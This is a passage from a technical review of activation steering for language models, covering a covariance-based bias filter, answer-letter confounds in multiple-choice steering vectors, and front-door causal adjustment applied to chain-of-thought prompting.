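Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for happiness and one for topic, both measured from the grand mean. Every happy text has a happiness of 1. Wedding texts have a topic value of 1.5 and tax texts −1.5. Since 90% of the happy texts are about weddings, the displacement is (1, 1.2), which is more topic than happiness. The many other classes are split evenly between weddings and taxes and lie practically at 0 on the happiness axis. This gives

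$$S_t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.2 \\ 1.2 & 2.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.2 \\ 1.2 & 2.25\,(1 - r) \end{pmatrix}$$

The table shows the steering vector when the method keeps one direction ($k = 1$).

| | Happiness | Topic | Cosine with the topic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| $r = 0$ | 0.80 | 1.32 | 0.85 |
| $r = 1$ | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| $r = 10$ | 1.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

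Without a penalty, the filter makes the vector worse because the happy texts vary more in topic than in happiness. At $r = 1$, the scatter of the other classes along the topic axis exactly cancels the target's. But happiness and weddings still occur together in the target class, and the two entries of 1.2 tilt the eigenvector toward the topic. Removing nearly all of the tilt requires a heavier penalty, so the result depends on choosing $r$ well.

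### The planted topic

Xenos and colleagues tested the filter by planting a bias in data from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues built from short descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, such as "references to islands and geographical locations". For each concept, GPT-4o mini writes 72 responses that work the concept into an answer. The negative examples, which all concepts share, are ordinary responses from the model to be steered. In the steering test, the model answers ten everyday instructions, and the score is the harmonic mean of a judge model's ratings (0, 1 or 2) for concept, relevance and fluency. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0, as when a response talks about islands and ignores the question.

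The planted-bias experiment used ten of these concepts. Xenos and colleagues grouped the instructions into five topics by clustering their hidden states. They built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single cluster. They compared the grand-mean vector $\delta_t$ with the filtered vector and with an oracle, which uses the true topic labels to remove the component of $\delta_t$ along the topic direction.

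| Vector | AxBench score, natural mix | AxBench score, skewed | Cosine with the topic direction, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand mean, no filter | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Filtered | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Oracle | not reported | 0.583 | 0 by construction |

The squared cosine, which is the topic's share of the vector's squared length, was 72% for the unfiltered vector and 0.5% for the filtered one. The filter also recovered 86% of the score difference between the unfiltered vector and the oracle. Some of that gain is unrelated to the planted topic, since the filtered vector already scored about 0.05 higher than the unfiltered one on the natural mix.

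This experiment is better evidence of bias removal than anything in the LLMGuardrail experiments, because the researchers knew what bias they had planted and measured it in the vector itself. But the conditions suited the method, because the topics came from clusters of hidden states and so differed along clear directions that a projection can delete. The other classes evidently did not have the same skew, or subtracting the grand mean would have removed most of the topic before any filtering. The experiment also measured how well the steered text expressed the concept, but not how often it drifted toward the planted topic.

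The experiment also planted the bias in the choice of examples rather than in the model's pre-training. Suppose a model has learned to represent happiness partly along its weddings direction. Even a balanced set of happy texts would then give a vector with a weddings component. The filter could remove this component if the other classes vary along that direction, but nobody has tested this by planting such an association in pre-training. Removing the component might also weaken the steering if the model's later layers use it to produce happy text.

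### Three models and four benchmarks

The main comparison covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It included 50 AxBench concepts, TruthfulQA, the Big Five personality traits and seven emotions. For traits and emotions, the score is the strongest expression (0 to 100) that a method reached while fluency and task adherence both stayed above 85. The table shows the results for Gemma.

| Method | TruthfulQA, true × informative | AxBench | Big Five | Emotions |
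|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| First principal components | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Contrastive covariance steering outperformed all six other methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On AxBench it led the next best method by 0.28 to 0.32 points. The closest result was for personality on Llama, where it scored 83.1 and Linear-AcT scored 82.9. Linear-AcT shifts and rescales each number in the hidden states at several layers. When Xenos and colleagues raised the quality threshold from 85 to 90, Linear-AcT scored highest on personality, although on Gemma it had no qualifying result for one of the five traits.

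The method had more settings to tune than most of the methods it was compared with. Xenos and colleagues chose $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept by cross-validation, with values of $r$ between 0 and 300 on AxBench. With $k$ fixed at 32 and $r$ at 1, the method still beat all the others in 10 of the 12 combinations, but its AxBench scores fell by 0.14 to 0.19. Tuning explains a good part of its lead on AxBench, but not all of it.

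Filtering and subtracting the grand mean both improved AxBench scores. Filtering raised the score of an ordinary difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36 points and that of the grand-mean vector by 0.17 to 0.19. Subtracting the grand mean helped even without the filter. One likely reason is that GPT-4o mini writes the positive examples in AxBench's original data and the steered model writes the negative ones, so the difference of means includes the difference between the two models' writing styles. Nearly all the classes used to compute the grand mean come from GPT-4o mini, so subtracting it removes most of that model's style. If this explanation is right, AxBench's original data already contains a bias, even without a planted one.

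TruthfulQA is harder to explain as bias removal. Llama's score there rose from 51.8 without steering to 80.3. But with only two classes, truthful and untruthful, the grand mean lies exactly halfway between them. Their displacements are then equal and opposite, so $\delta\delta^{\top}$ is the same for both classes and cancels at $r = 1$, the value that cross-validation chose in five of six cases:

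$$A_t = \Sigma_{\text{true}} - \Sigma_{\text{untrue}}$$

The filter therefore ignores where the two classes lie. It keeps the directions along which truthful answers vary more than untruthful ones, and it is not obvious why these directions should represent truth. Topic imbalance is also an unlikely explanation, because TruthfulQA lists true and false answers to the same questions. In the emotion tests, cross-validation chose $r = 0$ for 5 of the 21 emotion-model pairs, so the penalty on other classes had no effect in those cases. The filter can evidently improve scores for reasons other than the one it was designed for.

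A study with human raters supports the judge model's ranking on AxBench. Twenty-three people rated 296 responses without knowing which method had produced them, and their ratings put the five conditions in the same order as the judge's. Contrastive covariance steering scored 1.01 with both the raters and the judge, while the runner-up, Linear-AcT, scored 0.50 and 0.66. Contrastive covariance steering's advantage came from expressing the concept, and it did somewhat worse on fluency and relevance. Individual ratings are less reliable than the ranking. Most responses had only one rater, and when several people rated the same response, they gave the same concept rating 55% of the time. The study included no prompted responses, so it doesn't show how the method compares with prompting.

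### Prompting on AxBench

Prompting still beats contrastive covariance steering on AxBench, on all three models:

| Model | Prompting | Contrastive covariance steering | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.03 | 0.84 | 0.48 |

The prompt was a single template sentence that asked the model to focus on incorporating the concept. Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each concept, so this was not an especially strong version of prompting. Xenos and colleagues suggest that explicit instructions work particularly well for topics. Their method outperformed prompting on the other three benchmarks for every model, though the margin for personality on Qwen was only 86.3 to 85.8. A model can easily follow an instruction to mention islands, but an instruction to be truthful doesn't identify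 the misconceptions the model has learned. On Gemma, the truthfulness instruction even lowered the TruthfulQA score.

The advantage of prompting also shrinks in long conversations. Xenos and colleagues ran 30 conversations of 20 turns per method with Qwen3 8B, on five concepts. The share of replies that the judge rated at least 1 for both concept and fluency fell from 91% in the first three turns to 71% in the last three with prompting, and from 93% to 80% with contrastive covariance steering. The prompted replies stayed fluent but lost the concept, while the steered replies kept the concept but became less fluent (from 98% to 83%). With ordinary difference-of-means steering, the share fell from 36% to 10% as the model got stuck repeating itself. The prompt appeared only at the start of the conversation, and repeating it might have prevented some of the decline.

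Methods that train the steering vector have overtaken prompting on parts of AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared hidden states for the same response with and without a steering prompt. The prompt changed the states of some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, while most steering methods add the same vector to every token. To imitate the effect of successful prompts, they therefore trained a direction for every layer and a small function that sets the strength for each token. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained a vector and its strength together and added the vector only to a few tokens at the beginning and end of the user's prompt.

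| Model and layer | Prompting | Heyman and Vandeputte | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | not tested | 0.803 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.871 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 1.120 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, layer 32 | 1.060 | not tested | 1.102 |

These scores come from a different judge model and different sets of concepts, so they are not directly comparable with those of Xenos and colleagues. But they show that prompting's lead on AxBench does not reflect a general limit on activation steering. The way a direction is selected also matters. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) chose sparse-autoencoder features by their effect on the output and nearly tripled the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for such features.

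Steering that scores higher on AxBench can also damage the model's other abilities. Bao and colleagues gave the steered models school arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5 32B solved 97% of them without steering and 93% with a steering prompt. With the vector that beats prompting in the table, it solved 79%, and with a comparable vector added at every token, only 7%. Prompting, however, was overridden most easily when the user's request told the model to avoid the concept.

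### When the topic belongs to the concept

Many AxBench concepts are topics, such as words related to fishing or phrases about dog training. The filter has no information about which variation is incidental, so it penalizes whatever the other classes vary along, including content they rightly share with the target. If the target in the two-number example were "joy at weddings" instead of happiness, the topic component would be part of what the user wants, and setting $r = 10$ would remove almost all of it.

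The choice of comparison classes therefore matters. Xenos and colleagues varied the number of classes on 20 AxBench concepts. The score clearly improved when they added 5 to 10 other concepts to the shared negative examples, peaked at 0.814 with 20, and declined with 50. The decline may have occurred because a larger pool is more likely to include concepts closely related to the target, such as medical terms when the target is pharmaceuticals. However, the researchers drew the pools at random and did not test related and unrelated concepts separately.

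The opposite problem arises when no other class shares the unwanted variation. Suppose 90% of the happy texts are still about weddings, but all other texts are about taxes. The grand mean then lies almost at the tax texts, and the displacement is (1, 2.7). Since the other classes do not vary by topic, the penalty along the topic axis is zero for any value of $r$. The vector's cosine with the topic axis is 0.94 before filtering and 0.95 after. The same would happen if the target texts came from one website with its own formatting and the other classes came from elsewhere.

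Users of the method therefore don't have to label topics, but they do have to choose comparison texts that vary in everything the vector should ignore while holding constant whatever it should keep. That is difficult without some idea of what the unwanted association might be.

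## When a steering vector follows the answer letter instead of the meaning

Every answer in multiple-choice data has a letter, which makes one unwanted association easy to predict. A vector meant to make a model accept correction may partly just make it answer "A". *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this by measuring how the effect of steering differs from question to question. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested it directly by reassigning the letters after building the vector.

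### Why researchers use multiple-choice pairs

Contrastive Activation Addition uses multiple-choice pairs that end in one answer letter or the other. These pairs are convenient because, as Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, the letter is a single, well-defined place to record the hidden state. A free-text answer has many tokens, so researchers have to decide whether to average over them or pick one.

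This format is also easy to score, since it only requires comparing the model's scores for the two letters. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) used it to show that its results did not depend on a judge model. It built pairs from TruthfulQA by listing the correct and incorrect answers in random order, then appending the letter of one or the other.

But the letter is also the only visible difference within a pair. If the desired answer were always A, the vector would contain the whole difference between the states for "A" and "B". If it were A in 75% of the pairs, half of that difference would remain, because the 25% with B would cancel an equal number with A. The same applies to "Yes" and "No" in datasets with those answers. One question in Tan and colleagues' data asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved". The options are "(A): No"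 and "(B): Yes". The desired answer is the second, so the vector could pick up either "B" or "Yes".

### Inputs that steering moves the wrong way

Tan and colleagues were the first to analyze how much steering varies between examples. They used 40 datasets, most written by a language model to test an assistant's opinions, personality and attitudes to risk. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at layer 21. In every dataset, the desired answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No" where those were the options.

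For each question, Tan and colleagues subtracted the undesired letter's score from the desired letter's score at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a line to these differences and called its slope steerability. For example, if the difference is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 without steering and 2 at strength 1, steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means that the vector makes the desired answer less likely, and they called such inputs anti-steerable.

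Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Questions about short-sighted rewards formed two separate clusters. Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the datasets that responded worst and almost always found the same layer, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain the failures. Braun and colleagues later adopted the same measure of anti-steerable inputs.

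The position of the desired answer often predicted the slope, a pattern Tan and colleagues call steerability bias. Most datasets were easier to steer toward "Yes" than toward "No", but neither A nor B was generally easier. Steering worked better when the desired answer was B in a dataset about accepting a change of goals, and when it was A in one about self-awareness. The letter and the word "Yes" explained much of the variance in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others. Tan and colleagues report these shares only for individual datasets.

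### Why balanced data did not remove the bias

Let $h(A,+)$ be the average state at the letter A when A is the desired answer, and $h(A,-)$ the average when it is not. With balanced data, the steering vector is

$$v = \tfrac12\big[h(A,+) - h(B,-)\big] + \tfrac12\big[h(B,+) - h(A,-)\big] = \tfrac12\big[h(A,+) - h(A,-)\big] + \tfrac12\big[h(B,+) - h(B,-)\big]$$

Anything the letter A always adds to the state appears in both $h(A,+)$ and $h(A,-)$, so it cancels in the subtraction. This leaves the average of two differences, one measured at A and one at B. These differences need not be equal, and the later layers may still turn their average into a push toward one letter.

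If a steering vector raises the desired answer's lead by 0.5 because of the answer's meaning, and also raises A's lead over B by 1.5 whichever answer is desired, steerability is 2 on questions where A is the desired answer and −1 where B is. When the test set has equal numbers of both, the letter effect cancels out and the average is 0.5. But the vector still moves the model away from the desired answer on half of the questions, which form a separate cluster.

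Calibration, which corrects a model's preference for one letter, does not help either. It shifts the model's scores by a constant, so the line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. Tan and colleagues did not identify what causes the bias. Steerability across datasets was similar in the two models (a rank correlation of 0.77), which suggests that the cause lies largely in the data or in how the behavior is posed.

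They also tested the vectors after adding instructions for or against the behavior to the prompt. Datasets that had been easy to steer mostly remained so, with rank correlations of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen. The vectors transferred less well where the new prompt changed the model's normal behavior more, which is a drawback because people use steering to make models behave in ways they normally don't.

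### Freezing the vector and reassigning the letters

Gao and colleagues used NormBank, a collection of social situations that people have labeled taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. The two situations in a pair share the setting and the behavior and differ in one such detail. The test, called Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation, works as follows for steering from "taboo" to "expected":

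1. Show the model each situation with the options A (taboo), B (normal) and C (expected), and record the hidden state just before it answers.
2. Compute the steering vector as a difference of means, expected minus taboo.
3. Freeze the vector, the layer and the steering strength.
4. On new situations, change the options to A (expected), B (taboo) and C (normal).
5. Add the vector and measure two changes. The meaning effect is the change in A's lead over B, since A now stands for "expected" and B for "taboo". The old-letter effect is the change in C's lead over A, since those letters had these meanings when the researchers built the vector.

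The prompts in step 1 list the same options and have no answer letter appended. But the model is about to answer C on most prompts in one group and A on most prompts in the other, so the vector can contain the model's preparation to output a particular letter as well as its judgment.

Gao and colleagues ran the test on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected). The table gives the average changes in log-odds after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

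| Meaning of A / B / C | Old-letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

In the worked example (second row), steering multiplies the odds of the old target letter against the old source letter by about 20. The odds of the answer that now has the intended meaning fall by about 28%. With the original letters, the same vector multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 100, so that result alone would not reveal the problem.

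Meaning evidently contributes something to the vector's effect, even though the meaning effect is negative. If the vector only raised C and lowered A by the same amount, an old-letter effect of 3.00 would come with a meaning effect of −1.50, because A now stands for "expected". The observed meaning effect is higher, at −0.33.

If the effects of the letter and the meaning simply add, and the third option is unaffected, we can roughly estimate each effect. The last three rows swap only two labels, so averaging over their three contrasts separates the effects, giving 3.63 for the letter and 0.92 for the meaning. Their sum, 4.55, is close to the 4.63 measured with the original letters. By this estimate, about four fifths of the original gain came from the letters.

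Without steering, the models chose the right label only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. The old letters had the larger effect even on the 309 pairs that a model classified correctly under all six assignments.

### Letters, rows and other symbols

In these tests A was always in the first row, so what looked like a preference for a letter could have been a preference for a row. Gao and colleagues separated the two by testing all 108 combinations of six assignments of meanings, six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3). They matched symbols by their position in the set, so C corresponds to Z and 3. The table shows the average change in log-odds, without subtracting the effect of random vectors.

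| Model | Meaning | Old symbol | Old row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The symbol had a larger effect than the row in every model, and a larger effect than the meaning in three of them. In Qwen, the meaning had a larger effect than the symbol.

The averages combine effects that drop steeply from one set of symbols to the next. Mistral's old-symbol effect was 4.68 with A/B/C, 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits. The effect therefore depends mostly on the letters used to build the vector, and only a small part carries over when, for example, the third option has a different label.

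### Where in the network the letter takes over

Gao and colleagues steered at about three quarters of the model's depth in the main test. They also compared four depths, using vectors of equal length. The effects here are changes in the difference between two answers' probabilities.

| Depth | Old-letter effect | Old-letter effect minus meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.098 |
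| 75% | 0.215 | 0.236 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | 0.208 |

The meaning has a larger effect than the letter halfway through the network, but a smaller one later. Many researchers steer at middle layers. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) searched all layers of four models to find where steering worked best on seven behaviors. The best layers were at 35 to 52% of the depth in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and at 63 to 70% in Qwen2.5. Gao and colleagues' main test may therefore exaggerate the letter's share of the effect in typical uses of the method.

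Recording the states at the end of the situation, before the model had seen any options, cut the old-letter effect by 98%, from 0.218 to 0.004. But the meaning effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, and the vector hardly changed the answers, so this does not fix the problem.

To find the part of the vector responsible, they computed the gradient of the score difference between each pair of letters, which is the direction in hidden-state space that changes this difference fastest. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured over 90% of these gradients on other prompts. With these directions as the columns of $U$, the vector splits into two perpendicular parts:

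$$v = \underbrace{U U^{\top} v}_{\text{changes letter scores}} + \underbrace{(I - U U^{\top})\, v}_{\text{the rest}}$$

The first part makes up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produces 96.3% of the old-letter effect when added alone. The rest produces 1.0%.

Some of this concentration follows from the method, since Gao and colleagues chose the directions for their influence on letter scores. But random vectors of the same length within those directions had less than a twentieth of the effect, so the steering vector specifically points toward the old target letter. Deleting the part of the steering vector that lies in those directions does not leave a clean vector for the meaning, because the rest had a meaning effect of only 0.006, compared with 0.018 for the whole vector.

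### Exceptions in other tasks and models

Letter-following occurs with Inference-Time Intervention as well as Contrastive Activation Addition. Gao and colleagues tested this second method, which adds directions to the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the residual stream, and kept only the three models in which it worked with the original letters for their analysis. The old letters had a positive effect under all five reassignments, while the meaning had a positive effect under only two.

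The next test used MNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On average, the old letters again had more effect than the meaning under all five reassignments. In Qwen, though, the meaning had more effect every time, by 1.97 on average. Qwen was also among the best at the task without steering, which suggests that a model that understands the question better follows its meaning. Gemma doesn't fit that explanation, because it was right about 65% of the time yet had the strongest preference for the old letters.

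On Social Chemistry 101, a collection of actions labeled bad, ok or good, the average result instead favored the meaning under all five reassignments. The task may not be the reason, because Gao and colleagues steered Llama, Mistral and Gemma at about half their depth in this test, and at that depth the meaning had the larger effect on NormBank as well. They steered Qwen at its usual layer, but there the meaning already had the larger effect on NormBank and MNLI. Testing NormBank and Social Chemistry 101 at the same layers would show whether the task matters.

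### Averaging over every assignment

The NormBank vectors had an unusually strong link to the letters because "Expected" was C in every example used to build them, whereas Tan and colleagues balanced their data. Gao and colleagues therefore also built vectors under all six assignments of letters to answers, averaged them, and scaled the average up to the original vector's length. They then repeated the 108 conditions.

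This reduced the letter's advantage over the meaning in every model. The average fell from 0.58 to −0.96, so the meaning now had the larger effect on average, although the letter's effect was still slightly larger in Mistral. The gain with the original letters dropped from 4.62 to 1.26, while the gain when the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected" instead of a letter rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

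So balancing is worthwhile, and it lowers the headline score because much of that score came from the letters. This is consistent with the findings of Tan and colleagues, who looked at single questions, because a balanced vector can steer toward the meaning on average and still work much better when the desired answer has a particular letter.

### What happened in free text

Tan and colleagues relied on multiple-choice questions because earlier work had found that scores on them generally agreed with free-text behavior. Gao and colleagues checked this on Llama 2 with the published Contrastive Activation Addition vectors for three behaviors. They rated 918 free-text responses from 0 to 10, using the median rating from three judge models. On 180 of these responses, the ratings correlated at 0.93 with ratings from people who did not know which responses were steered. The table compares the change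 in the answer letters' log-odds with the change in the rating. Positive numbers mean more of the behavior.

| Behavior | Model | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| Refusal | 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 |

The multiple-choice and free-text results differ. The refusal vector strongly raised the multiple-choice score but did not make either model refuse more often in free text. The sycophancy vector did not raise the multiple-choice score but made the 7B model clearly more sycophantic in free text. Only the free-text changes for hallucination on the 13B model and sycophancy on the 7B model are statistically distinguishable from zero.

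Letter-following doesn't explain the refusal result. When Gao and colleagues swapped the letters of the two answers, the multiple-choice gains for hallucination and refusal stayed at 94 to 110% of their original size. These vectors evidently affect the choice between two written answers, but the effect doesn't always extend to what the model writes by itself.

Raj found a similar mismatch on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring each behavior from 0 to 4. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the sycophancy score from 2.29 to 1.35, and adding it raised the score to 2.77. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered refusal from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it did not raise the score (2.51). Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted, so steering gave no useful control over it. This seems to conflict with the average increase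 in hallucination that Gao and colleagues report, but their increase came almost entirely from the 13B model. Raj used only 24 prompts per behavior and did not check the judge against human ratings.

### What a multiple-choice gain can establish

If a steering vector raises the score more than random vectors do, its direction matters, at least in the tested format. Raj's vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while three kinds of control vectors had almost no effect. One control was built from the same pairs, with the positive and negative examples randomly swapped. This control rules out the possibility that the gain came from a general disturbance to the model, but it can't show whether the steering vector follows the answer's letter or its meaning. If the desired answer usually had the same letter, random swapping would remove both the letter and the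 behavior from the control vector.

Even a gain that survives a change of letters may not reflect the intended concept. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector from correct minus incorrect answers and added it to Gemma 3 4B on questions about social bias and safety. They measured the probability of the complete answers, not only of the letters. The vector favored whichever answer the model already gave a higher probability, correct or not. In this experiment, it behaved like a vector for confidence in the model's existing choice.

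Such a vector can raise the average probability of the correct answer without correcting any answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% on 70 questions and 40% on 30 others, for an average of 54%. If steering changes these probabilities to 80% and 20%, the average rises to 62%, but the model still prefers the wrong answer on the same 30 questions. The original experiments with Contrastive Activation Addition reported averages of this kind. Counting how many answers change, separately for questions the model originally got right and wrong, would reveal the problem.

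Showing that a vector controls the meaning of an answer requires a test with the answer letters reassigned, and showing that it affects behavior requires a test on text the model writes freely. The first test takes little extra work because the vector stays frozen and only the same questions need to be scored again.

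## Front-door adjustment applied to prompts and to activations

Reassigning answer letters exposes a bias only if researchers already suspect that the letters cause it. Front-door adjustment, a method from causal inference, can in principle remove the influence of a confounder that nobody has measured or identified. Researchers have applied it to prompts since 2024 and, more recently, to activations.

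### The front-door formula

The standard example concerns smoking. Suppose a hidden gene makes people more likely to smoke and also more likely to get lung cancer. The gene opens a backdoor path between smoking and cancer, and an analyst who can't measure it can't block that path. But suppose smoking causes cancer only through tar deposits in the lungs, which doctors can measure:

$$\text{smoking} \rightarrow \text{tar} \rightarrow \text{cancer}, \qquad \text{smoking} \leftarrow \text{gene} \rightarrow \text{cancer}$$

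Let $X$ be smoking, $Z$ tar and $Y$ cancer. $P(y \mid x)$ is the cancer rate among people who smoke. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the rate that would result if someone made everyone smoke, whatever their genes. The analyst estimates the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer separately.

1. The gene affects tar only through smoking, so the raw comparison is correct for the first link: $P(z \mid do(x)) = P(z \mid x)$.
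2. The second link has a backdoor path, tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer. Comparing people with the same smoking status blocks it. The analyst then averages over smokers and nonsmokers according to their shares of the population: $P(y \mid do(z)) = \sum_{x'} P(y \mid z, x')\,P(x')$.

Combining the two gives the front-door formula:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(z \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid z, x')\, P(x')$$

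The inner sum always includes both smokers and nonsmokers, even when the analyst wants the risk for smokers. *A Proof of the Front-Door Adjustment Formula* (2018) derives the general theorem, which requires three conditions:

- Every causal path from $X$ to $Y$ passes through $Z$.
- No open backdoor path connects $X$ and $Z$.
- $X$ blocks every backdoor path between $Z$ and $Y$.

The data must also contain every combination of $x$ and $z$ that the formula uses.

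The following numbers are invented. As in *front door criterion* (2025), 95% of smokers and 5% of nonsmokers have tar in their lungs. Half the population smokes.

| Group | Share of population | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers with tar | 47.5% | 85% |
| Smokers without tar | 2.5% | 90% |
| Nonsmokers with tar | 2.5% | 5% |
| Nonsmokers without tar | 47.5% | 10% |

In the raw data, 85% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers get cancer. The inner sum gives a risk of (85% + 5%)/2 = 45% with tar and (90% + 10%)/2 = 50% without it. Weighting these by how often smokers and nonsmokers have tar gives a risk of 45% if everyone smokes and 50% if no one does, so smoking now appears slightly protective. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Causal Inference* reports the same 45% and 50% for this example.

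This reversal depends on the first condition. If smoking also caused cancer by a route other than tar, the analyst would wrongly attribute that harm to the gene.

### Prompts, reasoning and answers

*Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applies the formula to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt $X$ replaces smoking, the reasoning text $R$ replaces tar, and the answer $A$ replaces cancer. The hidden confounder $U$ stands for biases from pre-training, such as a learned link between certain phrases and certain answers.

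Their main baseline is plain voting, usually called self-consistency. The model answers the same question many times with some randomness, and the most common answer wins. Causal Prompting adds several steps:

1. Sample 40 reasoning texts for the question.
2. Turn each text into a vector with a small language model, and group the vectors into eight clusters. The text closest to the center of each cluster represents it, and the cluster's share of the 40 samples is its weight. This share estimates $P(r \mid X)$.
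3. For each representative, search the training set for examples whose wrong reasoning resembles it. Show the model these examples with their corrections, and ask it to improve the representative. Do this ten times and record the answers.
4. Add up the weighted shares and choose the answer with the highest total.

With $|C_k|$ for the size of cluster $k$, $m = 40$ and $T = 10$, the score of an answer is

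$$P(A \mid do(X)) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{8} \frac{|C_k|}{m} \cdot \frac{\text{number of the } T \text{ answers equal to } A}{T}$$

In one Causal Prompting example, a merchant can buy jewelry worth $5,000 that should gain 2.5%, or electronics worth $8,000 that should gain 1.2%. The task is to find the highest possible profit, which is $125 from the jewelry. Of the 40 samples, 19 gave $96 and 18 gave $125, so plain voting picks the wrong answer. Causal Prompting gives $125 a score of 0.755 and $96 a score of 0.173.

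The clustering reversed this result before any revision. Six of the eight representatives already gave $125, and their clusters contained 33 of the 40 samples. Only 18 samples gave that answer, so at least 15 of the 33 gave a different one. Right and wrong solutions had almost the same wording until the last step, so they ended up in the same clusters, and in these six the text at the center happened to be right. Revision then lowered the score of $125 from 0.825 to 0.755.

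### What the hidden confounder could be

To be a confounder, $U$ must influence both the prompt and the answer. A finished model's weights are fixed, so they can't make the prompt and the answer vary together. Users also write their prompts without consulting the weights, so no arrow points into $X$, just as none points into the steering prompts of Chu and colleagues. *Reconciliation of back-door and front-door adjustments* (2024) shows that $P(y \mid do(x))$ equals $P(y \mid x)$ in a randomized design. Sampling a model's answers to a prompt therefore already estimates that prompt's causal effect.

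So if the conditions held and every estimate were exact, Causal Prompting would choose the same answer as plain voting with enough samples. Any improvement over plain voting has to come from something other than front-door adjustment.

A confounder is more plausible in the training text, where the subject of a web page may influence both the questions people ask and the answers others give. A model could learn the resulting correlation. Adjusting for this would mean placing the same reasoning after many different questions and averaging the answers, as the analyst averages over smokers and nonsmokers. The merchant's calculation, for example, would have to follow questions about trains and recipes. Zhang and colleagues keep the question, because changing it would change its meaning, and vary only the worked examples. They also pick the most similar examples instead of averaging over all of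 them. Picking examples at random would be closer to the formula, but it lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 62.8% to 53.0%.

It is also doubtful that the front-door conditions hold. The model still has access to the prompt while it generates the answer, so the reasoning text doesn't intercept every path from the prompt to the answer. Zhang and colleagues motivate their method with earlier findings that answers often don't follow from the written reasoning, but this would make the reasoning a poor intermediate variable.

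Pre-training bias could also affect the reasoning itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but omit the arrow for simplicity, because they observed that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong in the last step. In the merchant example, however, the last step is part of the reasoning text. The wrong samples state that the merchant should choose the option with the higher final value.

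### The gain over plain voting

Causal Prompting scored higher than plain voting on all seven datasets with all three models tested (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo). It generates up to 80 answers on top of the 40 initial samples, but the extra samples don't explain the gain, because it also scored higher on Llama 3 when both methods used the same amount of computation. Voting leveled off as the number of samples rose toward 100.

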